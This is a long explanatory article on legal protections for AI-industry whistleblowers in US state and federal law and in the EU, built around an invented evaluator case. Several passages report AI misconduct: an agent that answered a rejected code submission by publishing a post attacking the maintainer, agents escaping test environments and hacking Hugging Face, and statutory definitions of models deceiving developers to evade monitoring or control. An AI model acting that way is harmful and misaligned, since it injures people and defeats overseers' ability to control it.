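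The closest known real incident involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting software Matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected code submitted by an AI agent because the project wanted a human contributor to take responsibility for it. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post came without a prior demand, so it was not blackmail, and outsiders could not verify how far an unnamed operator had steered the agent. Shambaugh had to defend his reputation in public over an ordinary decision about whether to accept a system's work.

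## Which US laws protect a worker who reports a danger or refuses to take part?

The 2024 Right to Warn letter criticizes whistleblower law for focusing on illegal conduct, when many of the dangers of AI break no law. For example, no general federal statute appears to forbid a company from releasing a model that it knows could help someone make a biological weapon. Congress has protected whistleblowers industry by industry, including in aviation, nuclear power and car making, but has not yet done so for AI developers. Protection therefore comes mostly from the states, and it depends on who the worker is, where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

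An invented case helps compare the laws. An evaluator works in California for a large frontier developer, testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. She finds that a new model gives a novice detailed, workable help. Her manager tells her to sign a summary stating that the safeguards are adequate, and she refuses. She then describes her findings to (a) her manager, (b) the state attorney general, (c) a contact at a third-party evaluator and (d) a reporter. The company dismisses her.

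### California's general whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, on which both Kim and Gruendel rely, applies to employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal regulation.

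Several parts of this protection are useful to safety staff. It applies even when reporting is part of the job, so a company can't argue that an evaluator who reported a bad result was only doing her job. It also applies when the employer believes that she has disclosed something or may do so. A company that dismisses an evaluator because it fears she will call the attorney general breaks the law even if she never meant to call. A company also may not punish her because a relative made a report, which matters in a region where couples often both work in AI.

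Independent contractors get no such protection, although frontier developers often hire them to evaluate models or attack them to find weaknesses. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee. Agency workers have a better argument for protection, because section 1102.5 also binds a "client employer", broadly a business that takes on workers through a labour contractor.

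The main difficulty for a worker is naming the law that the employer broke. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. California sued anyway in November, and the caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute.

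Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned her manager in June that agents were getting out of their test environment. The state now calls that conduct illegal, but few people could have named the statute at the time. A court might find that she reasonably believed the law was being broken, or it might decide that she had reported only a danger.

A worker who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages, her lawyers' fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. The employer may also have to reinstate her, according to a notice that CSUSB, a state university, gives its staff.

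### SB 53 and dangers that break no law

SB 53 added two sections to the Labor Code that protect workers who report some dangers even if no law has been broken. These sections bind only frontier developers, which the act defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted two companies publicly known to have passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have probably added others. The act does not protect a nurse who overrules an alert or an engineer at a robot maker.

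Even at a frontier developer, only a "covered employee" can rely on the new protection for reports of danger. In the text on FindLaw, that is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without permission, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
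- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to LawAI, this definition could cover almost anyone who works on information security, because the theft of weights is on the list. Read more narrowly, it would cover only the safety team, or only those members who handle catastrophic risks. No court appears to have chosen between these readings. The hypothetical evaluator qualifies under any of them, but a colleague who designs the chat window and notices the same danger probably does not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility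 and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines that as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

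- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator's finding fits the first of these if the weapon could plausibly hurt more than 50 people. The definition excludes output that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so the company would probably reply that the model only repeated public information. The evaluator would then need to show what the model added, such as correcting a novice's mistakes.

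Small changes to the facts would remove her protection. Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons, so a warning like Kim's would not qualify if it was about bombs, but might if it was about biological weapons. A cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. LawAI adds that a risk of 49 deaths is too small, and that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened separately. It also worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can confidently calculate the toll of a new kind of risk.

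Employees who cannot meet this test can still report that the company has broken SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 protects reports of any violation of state law. This protection may prove more useful, because SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Staff can therefore report these developers for breaking their own published commitments.

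In February 2026 a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, according to Fortune (2026). For legal protection, an OpenAI employee who took the same allegation to the state would have needed only reasonable cause to believe it, even if the company's reading of its framework turned out to be correct.

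Under the act, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to four recipients: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the issue. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the phrase may leave out members of Congress. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. Exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024 could therefore no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting such a risk to the attorney general.

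Lawyers disagree about what a worker can win. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, tells employers that covered employees may claim damages for any harm suffered, as well as an injunction (a court order) and lawyers' fees. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal commentary, says they can get only injunctions and fees. The statute's text on FindLaw mentions fees and injunctions but has no clause on damages. Its remedies add to those under other state laws, so a dismissed evaluator would probably also claim damages for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy in the same suit. Tech Policy Press criticises the act for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for suing.

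The injunction could help a worker more than the money. A court must grant appropriate relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A judge could presumably order a company to keep employing an evaluator while the case continues, so that her shares keep vesting and her colleagues see that she still has her job.

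Fines are unlikely to deter a large developer. The state can seek up to $1 million for each breach of SB 53's publishing and reporting duties, but according to LawAI, the penalty for retaliation remains $10,000. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that much about every ten minutes.

### The burden of proof, step by step

California makes the employer, which holds most of the evidence about its own motives, prove part of the case. SB 53 and section 1102.6, which governs claims under section 1102.5, use the same two steps:

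1. The worker proves that her protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment. She has to show only that this is more likely than not, and the disclosure need not have been the main reason.
2. The employer then has to prove that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had disclosed nothing. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that its account is highly probable.

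Suppose the evaluator did copy test logs to her own laptop, and her company says it dismissed her for that. She produces a message in which her manager complains about her warning and asks how soon the company can dismiss her. That should be enough for the first step. The company must then show how it has treated other people who copied logs. If jurors think it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her over the laptop anyway, it still loses, because 60 per cent is well short of highly probable.

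She might have lost under an older test, which comes from a 1973 Supreme Court case on job discrimination. Under that test, the worker establishes a basic case, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the worker must then prove that the reason is a pretext. This is hard when the employer had both a good reason and a bad one, because the stated reason is true. California's Supreme Court rejected that test for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) warns employers that the ruling makes these claims harder to defend against. Lawson, a paint salesman, had reported his supervisor for allegedly ordering staff to mistint slow-selling paint so that a shop would have to discount it. His employer said it had dismissed him for missing his sales targets.

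The rule would matter in a case like that of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Even if OpenAI proved that they had mishandled information, it would also have to show that it would have dismissed someone who did the same but had never warned about anything. That would be hard to do while keeping its reasons private. But the researchers would first have to prove that their warnings were protected disclosures, and warnings that models were becoming harder to monitor might not meet SB 53's threshold.

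Employers can fairly object that these rules help a poor performer who expects to be fired and files a report for protection. The laws only partly prevent this. The report must have a reasonable basis, and an injunction under SB 53 cannot stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

### Refusing to sign

The evaluator refused an instruction before she told anyone outside the company, and California law protects refusals less than reports. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but its rule on refusals covers only activity that "would result in" a violation and does not mention reasonable belief. So in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that the worker must show that the activity would actually have broken a law. An evaluator who reasonably but wrongly thinks an instruction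 is illegal may therefore lose her protection if she refuses it, though she would keep it if she reported it.

Whether the evaluator may refuse to sign therefore depends on what the summary is for. If the company intends to repeat it in a public safety report, signing would help the company make a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids large developers from making. If the summary is an internal note that is merely too optimistic about the evidence, signing it probably breaks no law, and firing her for refusing probably wouldn't either.

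California's rule on wrongful discharge can add damages when an employer dismisses someone for refusing to commit an illegal act. It dates from a 1980 case, *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield*, in which an oil company employee said he had lost his job for refusing to help fix petrol prices. This rule also applies only if following the instruction would have broken a law.

SB 53's worker provisions do not mention refusal, but people who refuse usually give a reason, and the reason can be a protected disclosure. If the evaluator writes to her manager that she won't sign because the model could help someone kill hundreds of people, she has reported a catastrophic risk to a person with authority over her. The company would then have to prove that it would also have dismissed an employee who refused without explanation. It might succeed, since employers often dismiss people who disobey instructions,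 but it would need examples of such dismissals.

Federal workplace safety rules protect some refusals, mainly where a task puts the worker herself in real danger of death or serious injury, but in the invented case the danger is to the public.

### New York and Illinois

New York gives better protection to an evaluator who works there. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers reports of anything the employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of weapons. It also protects a worker who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such an activity. An evaluator in New York could therefore refuse to sign off a dangerous model even if releasing it would be lawful.

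The New York law also protects former employees and individual contractors. It would cover a freelance tester who reported a developer that had hired her. An employee of a third-party evaluator would have a harder time claiming protection for reporting a developer, because the law protects reports about the worker's own employer. The law also treats a threat to contact the immigration authorities about an employee or her family as retaliation, which helps staff whose visas depend on their jobs.

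In New York, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem before going to a public body. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, if the activity could endanger a child, or if she reasonably believes either that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or to physical harm, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The invented evaluator met the requirement when she told her manager, although the company might argue that she didn't give it enough time to respond.

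Section 740's burden of proof helps the worker less than California's does. The employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than her protected conduct, and it does not need clear and convincing evidence to prove this. The remedies are stronger. A court can order reinstatement or pay in its place, lost wages and benefits, lawyers' fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton". The worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. If her case had no basis in law or fact, the court can order her to pay the employer's lawyers' fees.

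Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also protected workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It still protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity only if they believe in good faith that the activity would be illegal.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI that take effect in January 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act built on SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Neither law appears to contain its own protection against retaliation, but both should help workers indirectly. Each gives developers new legal duties, and a worker who reports a breach is reporting a violation of state law, which the general whistleblower statutes already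 cover.

### When the danger is also a fraud on investors

Federal law can protect a worker if the company has misled investors about the danger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of companies with publicly traded securities and of their subsidiaries. It protects them when they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. The report must go to a federal agency, to Congress or to someone inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. These recipients do not include state attorneys general, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court held that the act does not protect leaks to the press.

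The evaluator would qualify only if the company were telling shareholders something that her results contradict, such as that every model passes strict weapons tests before release. She would first complain to the Labor Department, within 180 days. The burden of proof follows the same two steps as California's. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that the worker does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses.

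Stock market listings are bringing more AI staff under this act. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, planned its listing for June 2026, and Anthropic was still preparing its own in November. OpenAI's staff will not be covered until their company sells securities to the public. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. Staff of a third-party evaluator might therefore have a claim if their employer punished them for reporting that a listed developer was deceiving its shareholders.

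The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and allows larger awards, including double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The evaluator told four others but not the SEC, so the act does not protect her. If she had also sent the SEC a written complaint that the company was deceiving its investors, she could have used both the act and the ban on impeding such reports, which came up in the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers.

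### Trade secrets

Test results on weapons are likely to contain trade secrets, and a company may both dismiss and sue an employee who discloses them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including contractors and consultants, immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

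The immunity does not stop the company from dismissing her. It also applies only to suspected violations of law, so it does not clearly cover a confidential report that a lawful model is dangerous. SB 53 narrows this second gap for covered employees, because suing them over a report that the act protects would look like retaliation.

Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. Read literally, this exception would let a company dismiss an evaluator for giving the attorney general the model's secret test logs, even if the logs prove that the company broke the law. SB 53's own provisions have no such exception. An employee who can rely only on section 1102.5, such as the colleague who designs the chat window, is safer describing the violation to the state than copying the documents.

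### What the evaluator could claim

The table assumes that she reasonably believes what she reports, and each row assumes that she meets the law's conditions on place and employer.

| Law | Refusing to sign | (a) Telling her manager | (b) Telling the state attorney general | (c) Telling a third-party evaluator | (d) Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected only if signing would actually have led to a violation of law | Protected if she believes a law was broken | Same, but disclosing trade secrets may cost her the protection | Not protected | Not protected |
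| SB 53 | Not protected by itself | Protected if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk test or the company broke SB 53 | Same | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Protected if she believes the activity is dangerous or illegal | Protected | Protected, usually after she has told a supervisor | Not protected | Not protected |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Protected if she believes signing would break a law | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
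| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (listed companies) | No express protection | Protected if she believes the company is deceiving shareholders | Not protected, because the agency must be federal | Not protected | Not protected |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Not protected | Not protected unless she also reports to the SEC | Same | Same | Same |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Not relevant | Not relevant | No liability for a confidential report of a suspected violation, but she can still lose her job | No immunity | No immunity |

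The third-party evaluator column may surprise safety staff, since some of them, like the researchers OpenAI dismissed, talk to these evaluators as part of their work. Telling a government testing body, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably count as telling a "federal authority" under SB 53, even though the technical conversation might be the same as one with a third-party evaluator.

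Unprotected disclosures can also weaken a worker's retaliation claim. The company will say that it dismissed the evaluator for giving confidential test results to a reporter. Even if she proves that her report to the attorney general contributed to her dismissal, the company can try to show that it would have dismissed anyone who leaked test results to the press, and a jury might well find that highly probable. But if the company decided to dismiss her before it learned of the leak, the leak could not have been the reason. Federal labour law may protect employees who speak to the press together about their working conditions, but it does not help someone who acts entirely alone.

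### Claims and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no worker appears to have publicly brought a retaliation claim under SB 53, and the state has announced no action over retaliation under it. This is only weak evidence that developers are complying, because the law has been in force for just 11 months and many employment disputes end in private arbitration or a settlement. The protection for covered employees may also be too narrow for the disputes so far, and a worker who was unsure whether she qualified would probably sue under section 1102.5 first.

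The state has been more active in enforcing the law against companies. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October over cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) encouraged anyone with information about such incidents or risks to come forward. The lawsuit followed in November, and Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The caption does not cite SB 53, but an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still play a part. No public penalty seems to have followed the watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

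A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law also has no guarantee that anyone will act on the report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. Under the provisions that Counsel Stack reproduces, the attorney general may forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

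From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on what covered employees have reported, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. The reports will show whether people use the law, but not necessarily what happened to those who did. The law may also change. In September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order convening experts to recommend ways of strengthening California's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

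## What would the proposed federal AI whistleblower act change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers nationwide when they report certain dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and Congress has not passed it. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, write that Congress acted too late in finance, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that lawmakers already know how AI companies keep staff quiet.

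### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports on two subjects. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at least comparable to the state of the art. A worker at a frontier developer could report badly guarded model weights without showing that anyone had tried to take them.

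The other is an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough for both subjects.

The bill's danger clause would help safety staff most. When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects reports of it only if it could be catastrophic. The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it might protect a warning like Devin Kim's that a chatbot could help someone make ordinary bombs.

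The bill would also cover workers outside frontier developers. It has no size threshold for employers, and its definition of AI includes an "embodied robot", so it would cover safety staff at a company like Figure. It might cover a nurse who reports that her hospital is ignoring a dangerous AI alert. But the definition leaves out common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, and a hospital might argue that its records software is such a product. A claims reviewer who loses her job for missing a target like naviHealth's would still have no protection, because she hasn't reported anything.

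### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers employees and independent contractors, current and former. Freelance testers, whom California's general whistleblower statute leaves out, would gain most from this.

Under the bill, workers could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

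In the invented case, the bill would protect the evaluator's report to her manager if she reasonably believed that the company was responding inadequately. It is less certain to protect her report to the state attorney general. In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" normally means the US Attorney General, so she would have to argue that the state office is a "law enforcement agency", a term the bill does not restrict to federal bodies. Her disclosures to the third-party evaluator and the reporter, and her refusal to sign, would remain unprotected.

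### How a claim would proceed

The bill borrows most of its procedure from a federal law that protects aviation workers:

1. The worker complains to the Labor Department. The aviation law allows 90 days from the retaliation, and the bill sets no other deadline for this step.
2. The department notifies the employer and anyone else named in the complaint, then investigates. The burden of proof follows the same two steps as in California.
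3. If the department finds reasonable cause, it can order the employer to take the worker back. The employer can object, but the objection does not suspend this order.
4. If there is no final decision after 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year period for claims, which applies to the lawsuit in the fourth step. A worker who relied on it and skipped the first step could lose her claim after three months.

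Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add injunctions so that a worker can keep her job while her case continues. The reinstatement order would already partly do this, but federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders before a final decision.

A worker who wins her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. It is unclear whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which an Anthropic engineer's median pay is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it equity. If a court counted only cash, she would receive between $480,000 and $620,000 for one year's lost pay, roughly what she would have earned in cash and equity had she kept her job. If it also counted equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. Courts have disagreed on similar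 questions, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require a worker to go through arbitration before seeking help from the department or a court. Because arbitration is private, this limit would make the evidence in disputes like those at OpenAI more likely to become public. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, presents the bill as an answer to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

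But the bill does not forbid a company from asking a departing worker to sign such an agreement, and even unenforceable terms can keep people quiet. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a ban on contract terms that could discourage a protected report, modelled on the SEC rule that the OpenAI whistleblowers invoked in 2024.

### The argument over "substantial and specific"

The standard mirrors the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, so judges could draw on past rulings to interpret it. In one case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that understaffing endangered the public on parkways and in parks. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Chambers eventually won her job back. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts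 have never required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

The test is harder to apply to AI. The hypothetical evaluator's finding about biological weapons is easily serious enough, but nobody can say how likely it is that a customer would misuse the model, or when. An evaluator with the evaluation results could still describe a particular model and a particular kind of help. Balesni and Korbak would have had more difficulty, because they warned that a trend in model design would make future systems harder to monitor, and an employer could call that danger too remote to be specific.

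Gitau and colleagues object to a different part of the clause, the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. They say it would require a worker to establish both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. No comparable federal law requires this, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They recommend deleting the phrase.

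Their criticism is slightly too strong, since a worker needs only a reasonable belief about the company's conduct. But the phrase creates a problem for someone who discovers a danger. When an evaluator first tells her manager about a result, the company has had no chance to respond, so it can hardly have failed to do so. If the manager fired her that afternoon, the company might argue that she had not reported a violation. The phrase may be meant to exclude complaints about risks that a company is already handling well, but the reasonable-belief test would probably exclude many of those anyway.

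### What its supporters would add

The bill would stop a third-party evaluator from dismissing a researcher for telling a regulator about a developer, because a protected report need not be about the worker's employer. But it would not stop the developer, which does not pay her, from excluding her from future tests. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company, and Congress had to amend the law.

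They also want the bill to protect people who report breaches of state AI laws. Under the bill's current text, an OpenAI employee who reported that the company had ignored its published safety framework, in breach of SB 53, might have no federal protection unless the breach also involved a substantial danger or broke a federal law.

The bill would also increase the penalties for retaliation. A company could pay a fine of up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which is up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison. A worker whose visa was at risk could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. The bill would protect some public disclosures when official channels had failed or the danger was imminent.

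### Objections and replies

Published criticism of the bill is scarce, and the main objections are ones that employers could make to many whistleblower laws. One is that its terms are vague. The definition of a security vulnerability has no minimum severity, so a complaint about a single weak password might be protected. Such a complaint would usually do the company little harm, though, since a report to a supervisor mostly gives it a chance to fix the problem.

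Leaks are a more serious concern. The bill would let an employee describe secret model designs to any member of Congress, and some congressional offices guard secrets better than others. The bill limits this risk by not covering disclosures to the press and by protecting only a "lawful act", so stealing files would not be protected.

That condition could also hurt honest workers. Federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports of suspected violations of law. If an evaluator gave a regulator secret test logs about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that she had misappropriated trade secrets and so had not acted lawfully. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

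Under this bill too, poor performers could file a report for protection. The aviation procedure lets the Labor Department make someone who complains frivolously or in bad faith pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees, which is little deterrent when double back pay is at stake. The employer's main safeguard would be a written record of the poor performance from before the report.

One of the supporters' amendments would strengthen this objection. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when a punishment follows a protected report within 90 days, as California law already does for some claims. Safety staff who routinely report problems would almost always be within that period, so their employer would have to rebut the presumption almost every time it dismissed one of them. Excluding routine reports would avoid this, but it would take the presumption away from people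 whose job is to find dangers.

### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and Senator Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. The committee does not seem to have voted on it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House version, according to MeriTalk.

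In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Supporters of other measures often attach them to this bill because Congress passes one almost every year. The House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

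Grassley then asked the Senate in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection stops. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so the attempt had failed. Who objected, and why, does not appear to be public.

Earlier that month, Senator Rand Paul blocked a different AI bill by objecting to it. That bill would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. His argument would be weaker against Grassley's bill, which sets no requirements for how companies build AI.

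By early December Congress had not settled the final defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on AI chip exports but does not mention whistleblower protections, so it remains uncertain whether negotiators will keep Grassley's text. If Congress passes neither the bill nor the amendment before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses. The bill's original Senate sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan AI bills but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

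### Federal bills that would override state law

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a 269-page draft of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which could weaken state protections. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the draft includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward only "to an extent" and think Grassley's bill is stronger.

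The draft's authors later split it into separate bills, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists the duties the act would place on developers of frontier models: publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside review. The list does not include protection against retaliation, so the act may leave that to Grassley's bill.

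The June draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while preserving laws of general application. According to Trahan's office, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A court could decide either way on whether the suspension covers SB 53's worker protections. They are part of the California Labor Code, which suggests that they are employment law, but they apply only to frontier developers and depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

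California's general whistleblower statute and New York's section 740 apply to every industry, so they should survive. An evaluator in New York could therefore still have legal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but one in California might lose that protection unless Congress also passed Grassley's bill.

A federal override could also help some workers. If federal rules replaced SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and follow it, an employee who reported a breach would be reporting a violation of federal law. California's general whistleblower statute would still protect that employee, as would Grassley's bill if it became law.

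Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less stringent state laws, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Under that version, SB 53's worker protections would probably survive unless Congress added federal ones, in which case courts might have to decide which set was stricter. That would be difficult if Congress adopted Grassley's terms, because SB 53 protects reports of fewer dangers but lets workers go straight to court for an order protecting their jobs.

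## What protection do AI workers have in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

The European Union and the United Kingdom rely on general whistleblower laws that cover workers in every industry. Unlike California, neither has one written for AI developers. Since August 2026 the EU's law has also covered reports of breaches of its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems.

An invented case helps compare EU and UK protection. A company has offices in London and Paris, as Google DeepMind does. It is about to release a powerful new model to customers across Europe without testing whether the model could help make a biological weapon. A researcher in London and an engineer in Paris read the release plan and write identical memos objecting to it.

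### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The engineer's protection starts with the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets out what the member states' own laws must achieve, so she would sue under French law. Member states had until December 2021 to comply, and they may give workers more protection than the Directive requires.

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, board members, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and the staff of subcontractors. Former workers and job applicants also qualify. A candidate who learns in an interview that the company skips its safety tests can report it even if she is never hired. The ban on retaliation extends to threats, bad references, attacks on a person's reputation, industry blacklists and early termination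 of a contract for services.

The protection also covers staff of third-party evaluators. A worker may report a breach at another organisation she deals with through her job, and the protection against retaliation extends to the organisation she works for. If a developer cancelled an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's researchers had gone to a regulator, the evaluator itself could claim protection. The proposed US federal act would not give the evaluator this protection.

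When she reports, the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. A reasonable suspicion is enough. She can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, so she does not have to wait for the release.

Member states must encourage workers to report inside the company first, but the engineer may go straight to a public authority. She can go public if she has told an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip it if telling an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

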